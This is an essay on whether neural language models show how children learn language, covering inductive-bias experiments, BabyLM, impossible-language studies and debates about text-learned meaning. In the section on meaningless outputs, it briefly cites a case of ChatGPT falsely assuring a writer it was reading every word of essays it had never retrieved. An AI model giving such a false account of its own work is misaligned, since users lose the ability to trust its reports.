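The weakest bias came from training the network on an artificial language of brackets. For 2,000 training steps before it saw any English, the network predicted strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later on. To do this well, it must keep track of which brackets are still open, much as it must keep track of a subject in English until its verb appears.

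A second bias imitates a memory that grows with age, as Elman had done by wiping his network's context. It reduces the attention that a word pays to earlier words according to their distance:

attention score = usual score − distance × 0.6ᵗ

Here t is the number of the pass through the text. In the first pass, a word ten positions back loses 6 points. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, this cuts the word's weight to about 0.25% of what it would have been. By the tenth pass, the word loses only 0.06 points and keeps 94% of its weight.

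The strongest bias was explicitly grammatical. An automatic parser produced a dependency tree for every training sentence, and training pushed the model to attend, from each word, to words close to it in the tree. No child receives such trees, so this setup simulates a learner born with the ability to find them.

The trees helped most on BLiMP and two other broad tests of grammar, followed by the growing memory. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The trees improved performance on question formation and binding but not on islands, where brackets combined with the growing memory helped. None of the biases consistently closed the gap with children.

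Neither bias was enough, which is awkward for both empiricists and nativists. Empiricists would have liked a general bias such as limited memory to be enough, and many nativists think children have roughly the other bias, a built-in preference for syntactic trees. A nativist could answer that Universal Grammar also contains more specific constraints, for example on islands, and that a preference for trees is a poor substitute for these. Yang and colleagues also tested only one version of each bias, with a small network and one set of training settings.

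Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) transferred the prior of a Bayesian model to a neural network. The prior specifies which languages are more likely than others before the model has any data. They trained the network on many small artificial languages drawn from this prior, adjusting its starting weights until it could learn a new one from a few examples. The network could then also learn aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences. This shows that a network can acquire a strong bias without anyone programming rules into it. Whether such a bias counts as specific to language depends on which artificial languages the researchers choose.

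Training on material other than language can also help a model predict language. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Beinborn (2026) first trained models on music, artificial grammars or cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules). These models then predicted natural language better than models that started with random weights, but they did not reliably do better on tests of grammar and other linguistic abilities. Better prediction usually goes with better grammar, but these results suggest that some ways of improving prediction have little to do with grammar. Additional language data also helped more than training on the other material.

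### Learning words from recordings of individual children

All the models above receive text already divided into words or tokens, whereas children have to find words in continuous sound. Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reports in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* that Uri Hasson's group at Princeton recorded the speech around eight children during their first thousand days and trained a separate model on each child's recordings. One part of the model divided the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict each piece from the ones before it. The researchers trained the models on the recordings in chronological order and replayed each day's recordings at the end of that day, to imitate the way sleep strengthens memories.

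After about a simulated year, the models could recognise the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same rate as children. Models that received only part of the recordings or had no nightly replay learned far fewer words. The replay result is some evidence that children benefit from more than one exposure to what they hear, although one replay a day is much less repetition than ten passes through a whole text.

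These results concern words, not grammar, and text models learn words less like children do. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* concludes that children get better at learning words as they hear more language, but language models do not. In the 2026 BabyLM challenge, the organisers' GPT-2 model for the larger track tended to learn words in the opposite order to children, though the correlation was weak. The Princeton models differ from these in their input, training order and use of replay, so it is hard to tell which difference made their learning more child-like.

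### Optimistic and sceptical readings

In *Bigger is not always better* (2025), Ethan Wilcox and other BabyLM organisers reviewed the first edition of the challenge and argued that networks can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, although the successful methods are not yet plausible accounts of how people learn. They also see models of this size as useful for developing hypotheses about human learning, because researchers can control the models' input.

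Bazin and colleagues argue that such models have not refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently scores about 90% on BLiMP, which is roughly what an individual person scores, and the models do worse on the constructions that the argument is about. Bazin and colleagues think it is fair to compare the models with adults, because studies suggest that children process syntax much like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

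They also cite a test of inductive bias in which a model learns to label sentences. The training labels fit both a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". On a scale from −1 (always the surface rule) to 1 (always the grammatical rule), ELC-BERT scored −0.01 after training on 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million. Most other entries in 2023 leaned towards surface rules.

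The two readings differ mainly in emphasis, and each fits a different part of the evidence. Bazin and colleagues claim only that current models have not shown that grammar can be learned from child-sized text without a language-specific bias, not that it is impossible. Wilcox and colleagues accept that these models do not learn in a realistic way. The optimistic reading seems right about ordinary grammar, since GPT-BERT came within three points of individual people on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. But that is more than a five-year-old has heard, and GPT-BERT went through its text many times. The sceptical reading is clearly right so far about question formation.

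A defender of the child-scale version can argue that children might learn faster than neural networks because they have more than words to learn from. Yang and colleagues note that blind children also acquire language, so sight cannot be the whole explanation. If information from outside the words makes the difference, some of it must reach children in other ways, such as through touch, intonation or conversation.

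## Whether networks also learn languages that people cannot

Some critics of language models argue that a network that learns English would learn a language with absurd rules just as easily, so we can learn little about people from its success with English. This objection would still apply even if the network learned English perfectly from as few words as a child hears.

### The argument and who holds it

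An impossible language is an invented language with rules that, according to linguists, no human language could have. The usual examples have rules based on counting words. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, describes a rule that forms questions by moving the third word to the front. This turns "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?", but it also turns "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" The rule does not depend on grammatical structure, and linguists know of no human language with one like it.

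The argument has three premises:

1. People can acquire only some of the languages that one could invent. Chomsky has held this for decades, and the linguist Andrea Moro wrote a book about it, *Impossible Languages* (2016). Bolhuis and colleagues, who include Moro, cite brain-imaging studies in which impossible rules, unlike real ones, inhibited a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language.
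2. An innate bias sets this limit and also helps children learn quickly. This is Chomsky's Universal Grammar.
3. Language models have no such bias. In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that these programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In 2024, Bolhuis, Moro and two co-authors wrote that models produce impossible language at least as well as natural language.

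If all three are true, a model's success with English does not show how people learn it. Chomsky compared such models to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes", which allows every known law of nature but also everything that never happens.

The third premise had little experimental support at first. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) note in *Mission* that the premise's proponents cited only one experiment. In it, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020) found that recurrent networks learned subject-verb agreement accurately even from partly reversed sentences.

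The argument concerns what networks can tell us about people. It does not affect the in-principle or child-scale versions of the sufficiency claim, because a network that also learns languages people cannot has still learned English. But the evidence could also count against the nativists. If a general-purpose network learns real languages more easily than impossible ones, people may not need a language-specific bias to do the same.

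### Why a flexible network can still prefer simple patterns

The flexibility of neural networks does not establish the third premise. Experiments in 2016 showed that image-recognition networks could memorise completely random labels, and a network that can do that can presumably also learn to count words. But it may not learn this as readily as it learns the patterns of human languages.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes hard limits, which rule some solutions out, from soft preferences, which only make them less likely. Wilson illustrates the difference with polynomials, and a small version of the example shows how it works. The line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does the curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x. A hard limit might allow only straight lines. A soft preference allows both but penalises higher powers of x more:

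loss = misfit to the points + Σ 2ʲ wⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the number that multiplies xʲ. The penalty is 2 × 1² = 2 for the line and 2 × 3² + 4 × 3² + 8 × 1² = 62 for the curve, so it strongly favours the line. A fourth point at (3, 9) would change this, because the curve passes through it and the line misses it by 6. If errors are weighted heavily enough relative to the penalty, the model will now fit a curve instead, which a model limited to straight lines could not do. In Wilson's tests, a flexible polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a simple polynomial and an unpenalised flexible one, for every amount of data.

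Neural networks seem to have a similar preference even when nobody adds a penalty. Researchers traditionally expected a model's error on new data to fall and then rise as the model gets more parameters, because it begins to fit accidents of its training data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how the error may fall a second time, a pattern known as double descent, if researchers keep adding parameters after the model fits the training data perfectly.

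Wilson attributes the second fall to a preference for simple solutions. Once many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, training loss no longer distinguishes them. As the number of parameters grows, simple solutions take up more of the space of possible settings, so training is more likely to find one. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers picked parameters at random until the loss was low, and the resulting networks still did fairly well on new data. The preference therefore does not depend entirely on gradient descent. It is not unique to neural networks, since double descent also occurs in simple linear models.

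Wilson notes that many large language models do not have more parameters than training data, so double descent may not apply to them directly. But double descent shows that a very flexible learner can still have strong preferences. Such a learner might learn an impossible language but need more text to do so. A general preference for simplicity also might not match the human one, since "put the marker four words after the verb" is a simple rule too. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether networks favour human languages.

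### One sentence in ten versions

Kallini and colleagues made impossible languages by altering the English text of the BabyLM collection. The table shows how these changes affect the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." Most of the changes apply to tokens, and GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf".

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
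| Random shuffle, different every time | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Shuffle that depends on sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Same shuffle within each group of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reversal after a marker, R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
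| Full reversal | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Hop control: marker right after the verb | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
| Token hop: marker four tokens later | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word hop: marker four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

In the last three versions, the marker S replaces the verb's singular ending, and the marker P follows verbs with plural subjects. The reversed languages have a separate control, which is ordinary English with R inserted at a random place.

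For each version, Kallini and colleagues trained five small GPT-2 models from different random starting weights and measured their perplexity on 10,000 new sentences during training. Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, followed by the shuffles that depend on sentence length. It was lower for shuffles within small groups than for shuffles within large ones. Perplexity for the reversed languages was much closer to that of their control, and Kallini and colleagues call the differences between the hop languages "quite minimal". In all three families, the version closest to English had the lowest perplexity.

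The random shuffle is a poor test of a network's biases because it makes the text less predictable. A sentence of nine different tokens has 362,880 possible orders. If all are equally likely, even an ideal predictor needs log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits for the order alone, or about 2 bits per token. The other changes are reversible, so each original sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence with the same probability. An ideal predictor would have the same total surprisal for both, so any extra difficulty must come from the learner.

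Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, also object that the random shuffle has no structure to learn. They add that a shuffle that depends on sentence length creates a different random language for every length, which any learner would find difficult. The milder changes are therefore the most informative part of the experiment.

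### Information locality

In English, words that help predict each other tend to be close together. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 prefers English because of this property, called information locality. In the version with every other token first, "cleans" comes five places after "He" instead of right after it, so a network must look further back to use the connection. People may share this preference because their memory of earlier words fades as they listen.

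Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, tested the idea with a measure called m-local entropy. It is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a predictor that knows only the m − 1 symbols before it. If H(m) is the average surprisal of a whole stretch of m symbols, then:

m-local entropy = H(m) − H(m − 1)

They found that transformers and LSTMs had more difficulty with languages where this number was higher, both in altered natural text and in artificial languages.

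A preference for information locality should not make reversed English harder for a network to learn than English. Reversing a text leaves the probability of each stretch unchanged, so H(m) and H(m − 1) in the formula stay the same. This fits the small difference that Kallini and colleagues found. It also fits a 2024 study by Xiaoliang Luo and others, cited by Bolhuis and colleagues, in which models did equally well on normal and backward text.

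*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much larger difference, with a final loss of 1.81 for reversed text and 0.83 for normal text. But the study trained only one model on each version, so the result needs repeating. Kallini and colleagues acknowledge that the syntax of fully reversed English may look plausible, although the reversal would disrupt other features, such as how pronouns refer back to earlier words.

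### Do the experiments test the right rules?

The hop languages are the most relevant to the nativist argument because they contain the kind of counting rule that linguists consider impossible. The overall differences in perplexity were small, but Kallini and colleagues found a consistent difference at the markers. Models trained on the control language assigned a higher probability to the marker in its proper place than the other models did, and a lower probability to text that omitted it. All the models still learned their rule to some degree. The rule that counts tokens was easier to learn than the one that counts words, probably because the models' input consists of tokens.

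Hunter objects that this comparison does not test the claim that linguists make. In the control language, the marker comes right after the verb. In the word-hop language, it comes four words later. The two languages therefore differ in distance as well as in counting, and GPT-2 may simply find a distant marker harder to predict. Linguists say that people readily learn rules that link distant words through phrases but do not learn rules that link them by counting. A fair test would compare these two kinds of rule at similar distances. Hunter proposes a language in which the marker comes at the end of the verb's object:

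| Counting rule | Phrase rule |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

If networks have the human bias, they should find the language on the right easier to learn. Hunter acknowledges that linguists disagree about the structure of some sentences and that a program would have trouble placing all the markers correctly. The objection still seems right, because the word-hop language has the same structure-dependent agreement and question rules as English. GPT-2's slight difficulty with it is therefore weak evidence about whether the network prefers rules about phrases.

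Leivada and colleagues instead criticize how Kallini and colleagues rank their languages from less to more impossible. No accepted theory explains what makes one language more impossible than another, and nobody has checked the ranking with people. Leivada and colleagues also suggest that models do badly on shuffled text because it matches their training text poorly. This cannot explain the result, since Kallini and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of altered text.

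In their own experiment, Leivada and colleagues found that surprisal did not separate ungrammatical endings from merely odd ones. But their models had already learned English, so the experiment tested whether a model recognises a broken rule rather than whether it could learn a language with a different rule. Their ungrammatical phrases, such as "water cold", also follow the normal word order of Spanish, and they acknowledge that their multilingual models may have learned this order from other languages.

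### Results from other languages

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the experiment to 12 languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences to keep the content equal. They tested shuffles and full reversal but no counting rules. In 11 of the languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every point they measured. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than the real version, but the difference was not statistically significant. In some languages, including French and Portuguese, the real version's advantage shrank during training.

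They also found that perplexity only partly separated all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier that used the perplexities to label languages as real or impossible had a macro F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect separation. Macro F1 combines the share of each class that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right, and counts both classes equally. Because there were nine altered versions of each language, a classifier that called everything impossible would score about 0.47.

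Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no overall advantage for real languages over altered versions. They applied six changes to nine languages (Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian), which gave 54 comparisons. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of them, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). In most cases, the learning curves for the real and altered languages were nearly the same.

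Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder for GPT-2 to learn, but full reversal and swapping the first and third tokens of each sentence each made only two harder. Perplexity varied much more between languages than between versions of the same language. Russian and Italian, for instance, were harder than every altered version of the other seven languages. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 lacks the biases that shape human languages.

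All three studies used small GPT-2 models, but they trained them differently.

| | Kallini and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Training text | BabyLM | translations, about 10 million words in English | Wikipedia, 90 million tokens per language |
| Tokens | words and pieces of words | mostly words and pieces of words | whole words |
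| Models per version | 5 | 3 | apparently 1 |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | yes | yes | no |

The difference in tokens could matter a great deal. Shuffling pieces of words scatters the parts of "bookshelf" across the sentence and destroys some very predictable sequences, whereas shuffling whole words leaves each word intact. Part of the preference that Kallini and Yang found may therefore be for unbroken words, which has little to do with grammar. The gradual start is a less likely explanation, since Yang and colleagues say changing it did not affect Kallini's ranking.

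Some features of Ziv and colleagues' study make a preference harder to detect. They report about 81 hours of computing at roughly one hour per experiment, which is enough to train only one model on each of their 81 texts. If two versions of a text are almost equally easy to learn, the random starting weights could decide which one gets the better score. Their statistical test also counts only the direction of each difference, not its size, so a tiny effect from moving two tokens counts as much as a large effect from shuffling the sentence. They also test full reversal, which, as shown above, should make little difference to a network that prefers nearby connections.

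Ziv and colleagues acknowledge most of the technical differences but make the good point that a real bias should not disappear when researchers choose other reasonable settings. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that GPT-2 learns real languages better than shuffled ones, because they trained several models on each version. But this difference seems to depend on how researchers prepare the text, so it may not be a general effect of next-word prediction. Comparisons between languages are less informative in both studies, since perplexity also depends on how many forms words have and how the text is divided into tokens.

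### Unlikely word orders

Other experiments test networks on languages that are rare or unknown but not clearly impossible. Languages that put the verb before its object, like English, usually have prepositions, while those that put the object first, like Japanese, usually have postpositions, which follow the noun, as in "the house in". Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, broke five such patterns one at a time in English and Japanese text, then trained GPT-2 and a masked model on 100 million words of each version.

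By the end of training, perplexity was significantly higher for only one of the ten altered versions than for the real language. The models took longer to learn the altered versions of English, but showed no significant difference for Japanese over the whole of training. In a more specific test, the models chose between the two orders of the altered phrase. Those trained on the real language were more accurate over the course of training in all ten cases.

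Xu and colleagues argue that if a transformer prefers common word orders, people may not need a language-specific bias to prefer them too. However, they rearranged the sentences with an automatic parser that made many mistakes. When it moved prepositions in English, for example, about a fifth of its changes were wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered languages may have been harder to learn partly or entirely because they contained more errors.

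Yang and colleagues found the opposite effect when they put the determiners, numbers, adjectives and nouns in noun phrases into a fixed order. The orders they tried included two that no known language uses, as in "books three the fantastically interesting". Every fixed order gave lower perplexity than the real language, although the difference was significant only in English. They attribute this to exceptions in real languages, such as "a beautiful five days", which make text less predictable. But in a test that compared sentences in the two orders, models trained on the two unattested orders did worse than models trained on real text in all four languages studied. Perplexity alone can therefore mislead about which grammar a network learns better.

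### Do these results falsify language models?

Bowers and Mitchell conclude that networks do learn some languages that people cannot, which counts against them as models of human language learning. They argue that a network's trouble with randomly shuffled sentences is not evidence that it shares the human bias, because the "no free lunch" theorems imply that every learner does badly on some problems. In their view, learning even a few impossible languages shows that a network lacks that bias.

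The first half of this argument holds for random shuffles, but not in general. The theorems do not imply that real languages will be among the easy ones, so if a network repeatedly learns them more easily than reversible alternatives, that result is informative.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, also dispute Bowers and Mitchell's account of the evidence. Bowers and Mitchell say that Kallini and colleagues found two impossible languages harder to learn than English and several others almost as easy. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote that study, answer that every impossible version was harder. Both descriptions can be true because many of the differences were small. For GPT-2, the results contradict Chomsky's claim of "equal facility", but they do not show a strong bias against the rules that linguists consider impossible.

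Futrell and Mahowald's main reply is that a model can be informative without sharing every human bias. They think networks have many soft preferences, some useful only for language and some for other tasks too, and that the same could be true of people. On this view, children could have innate biases that make some grammars unlikely without ruling them out.

Futrell and Mahowald also question whether people meet the standard critics set for networks. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught people real rules of Italian and invented rules that depended on counting words. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the participants learned the impossible, word-counting rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones. By the measures used for GPT-2, these people would also have failed to distinguish possible from impossible languages.

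Bolhuis and colleagues also cite Musso's study for the difference in brain activity. That difference is compatible with equal speed of learning if people can learn a counting rule as a puzzle, using general reasoning instead of their ability to learn language. Hunter allows for this possibility. If it is right, equal speed does not disprove a special bias in people, so it cannot disprove one in networks either.

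A more informative test would check whether a network handles the two kinds of rule differently. Kallini and colleagues did something like this by replacing internal states of their hop models with states from sentences with a plural subject. In all three languages, the models carried the subject's number forward to the position just before the marker in much the same way. This suggests that GPT-2 treats a counting rule as ordinary grammar, which people do not do if the brain studies are right. But the test traced only the subject's number, not how the models counted.

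The evidence about people is thin as well. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that an often-cited 1993 study by Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli involved only one person, and that few theoretical claims about impossible languages have been tested systematically. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, point out that raising children with only an impossible language would be deeply unethical. Laboratory studies are short, and their participants already speak a language, which may affect what they learn.

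Kallini and Potts therefore want to use networks to study the limits of human language. Researchers would train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the results, and then change the models to make them learn more like people. For example, they could restrict a transformer's memory to strengthen its preference for connections between nearby words, as others have tried with small models. This plan is reasonable, but it requires independent evidence of which languages people cannot learn. Without that evidence, researchers could only adjust the models to fit their own assumptions. Hunter's pairs of languages would be a good place to start, because adults could learn small versions of them in the laboratory and researchers could compare their mistakes with those of the networks.

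## Whether text alone can teach meaning: the arguments

A network could master English grammar, and so distinguish well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones, without learning what any of them mean. Whether it could also learn meaning by predicting words depends partly on what "meaning" is. The word has at least four senses, which the sentence "The kettle is boiling" illustrates.

| Sense of "meaning" | In "The kettle is boiling" |
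|---|---|
| Reference | "The kettle" picks out a particular kettle |
| Relations among concepts | Kettles hold water, and boiling water is hot |
| Truth conditions | The sentence is true if the water in that kettle is boiling, and false if it isn't |
| What the speaker intends | The speaker may be offering tea, or asking someone to turn the kettle off |

Relations among concepts seem the easiest to learn from text, because they connect words to other words. The other three involve something outside language, and researchers are divided on whether text can teach them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

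### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known argument that it could not. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as the relation between an expression and the intentions that people can use it to convey. Speakers manage this because they share conventional meanings, which one can check against the world.
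2. A language model's training data contain only form, which means the marks or sounds themselves.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out how expressions relate to things outside language.
4. Therefore a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

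The octopus does well at small talk. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, and Bender and Koller think it would have nothing useful to say. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

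Today's models give sensible advice in such emergencies. This is weak evidence about prediction, since most of them have had further training, but it does cast doubt on Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people constantly have new things to communicate. A network can generalise to messages it has never encountered, which is also the answer to Miller and Chomsky's argument about word statistics.

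The argument is more convincing about reference. If someone put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it could not tell which was which. Bender and Koller also imagine a model given English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing to connect the two. If someone asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, the model would have no obvious way to identify which shapes are dogs.

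### Meaning as a word's role among other words

Bender and Koller accept that models learn "some reflection" of meaning from form, such as which words are similar. This fits the distributional hypothesis, proposed by the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Someone who reads "She peeled the dorrick", "The dorrick was too sour" and "Dorricks keep for a week in the fridge" will conclude that a dorrick is a fruit. Elman's network grouped "dragon" with "monster" on the same kind of evidence.

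A critic can object that readers manage this only because they already know what peeling and sourness are. Bender and Koller cite Stevan Harnad's example of a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning has to come from reference. People understand "justice", which has no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine", which could not have one. Even for a concrete term like "postage stamp", the object's typical look is not essential. A country could have stamps made of clear glass or stamps that exist only online, and people would still recognise them as stamps because they pay for the delivery of a letter. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of a word lies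 mainly in how its concept relates to others, such as payment and delivery. In physics, "force equals mass times acceleration" relates three concepts, and most people who use the equation could say little about what the terms ultimately refer to.

People's concepts shape what they write, so text contains clues to how those concepts relate. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They treat reference as one part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others, and they don't claim that text provides everything. On their view, the octopus doesn't know how coconuts look, so it lacks that part of the role of "coconut", much as people once used "water" meaningfully without knowing that water is H₂O.

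This is a good answer to the claim that a text-trained model has no meanings at all, but it works better for "justice" than for "coconut". A speaker who could not recognise a coconut would be missing something most people consider central to the word.

### Borrowing reference from a community

Conceptual roles also cannot determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. Before modern chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from sentences about "water", but they would have been talking about different substances.

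Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the difference lies in the word's history on each planet, and that such a history could help language models' words refer. In their main example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone. Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on experts who can.

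The words in a model's training text also have histories of this kind. So a model's "Peano" could refer to Peano even if the model had no other contact with him, as long as the model counts as a member of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does, because membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary person who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. They expect most people to agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. But people may agree because Izzy has a human mind, and whether a model has a relevantly similar mind is in dispute.

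Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that meaning requires the right kind of intentions, which models lack. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention settles whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend this to every word, since the letters alone do not determine which speakers' conventions apply. For example, "boot" can mean footwear or, in British English, part of a car.

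Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning even if the system that produced it intends nothing. In one conversation they discuss, ChatGPT assured a writer that it was reading "every word" of some essays it had not retrieved. The assurance was false, and only a meaningful sentence can be false, so anyone who complains that chatbots make things up already treats their output as meaningful.

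Stone and Stojnić's view fits how people use and criticise chatbots better than Mandelkern and Linzen's does, but neither view shows that a model has learned what its words mean. The words in a printed encyclopedia also refer to things, although the encyclopedia has learned nothing. Bender and Koller's argument is about learning, as Mandelkern and Linzen point out, so neither reply refutes it.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise warns that an appeal to history alone makes reference look too thin. It describes a stricter proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, which requires that a system's internal states carry information about the world and that some process of selection has given them that function. The proposal does not require direct contact with the world. It is debatable whether next-word prediction meets the second condition, because training favours whatever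 helps to predict the text, whether or not the text is true.

### What a learner can recover from assertions

These arguments rely on intuitions about strange cases. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, instead tried to prove what a learner could work out from strings. They started from another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model that reads all the Java code on the website GitHub and must then say what a program outputs. The code seems to contain no information about what happens when it runs. But programmers also write tests, such as this one in the language Python:

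x = 3; assert x == 3

The second part asserts that x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to be true, so a predictor could use them to learn what the code does. Bender and Koller accept this, but say the learner must already know how to interpret such tests, which they count as partial grounding.

Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with unlimited access to assertions, which can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context and always gets the right answer. If each expression keeps the same value in every context, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can succeed. To evaluate an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value. For both "2+2" and "1+3" that string is "4", so the learner can tell that the two expressions are equal.

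If values depend on context, the learner may fail. Suppose the language has a hidden number M, and its programs can test whether other numbers are smaller than M. The learner finds that 5, 80 and 1,000 are all smaller. M could be infinite or as small as 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M would have produced the same answers as an infinite one, so it can never be sure how the programs behave with numbers larger than those it has tested.

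This proof resembles Gold's theorem and sets a similarly extreme standard. A learner who watched the programs run would also be stuck unless someone revealed M, so the problem is not specific to text. If the learner only has to deal with numbers up to some maximum, it can find the answer quickly by halving the range with each question. Merrill and colleagues do not claim to prove anything about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder.

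The positive result is also limited, because the learner discovers that "2+2" and "4" are equal but not that either has anything to do with four apples.

### Reading entailment off probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that the probabilities of a perfect predictor can be used to determine entailment, given certain assumptions about how people write.

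The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two cats, and the language has only three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" (at least one) and "John has two cats". Every speaker knows the number of cats and says two sentences, which may be the same. If John has two cats, two of the sentences are true, and each possible sequence of them has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Otherwise only one sentence is true, and the speaker says it twice. So the probability of hearing "John has a cat" twice is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12. A perfect predictor would learn these values from the text alone:

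| First sentence, x | Second sentence, y | P(x, then y) | P(x, then x) | Does x entail y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John has two cats | John has a cat | 1/12 | 1/12 | yes |
| John has a cat | John has two cats | 1/12 | 5/12 | no |
| John has no cats | John has a cat | 0 | 1/3 | no |

The rule is that x entails y exactly when a speaker who has said x is as likely to add y as to repeat x.

Real people do not pick true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief, and who avoid saying what they have already conveyed. If "stop" means that the text ends there, x entails y when:

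P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

The right-hand side measures how rarely speakers repeat y instead of stopping. If they add "I have a cat" to "I have two cats" just as rarely, the addition must be just as redundant. According to a later correction, rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass this test.

Counting sentences is an impractical way to estimate these probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training text, and that testing ten-word sentences would take ten million times as much. A network can generalise instead of counting, but people rarely say the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to make the network estimate the probability of a repeat accurately.

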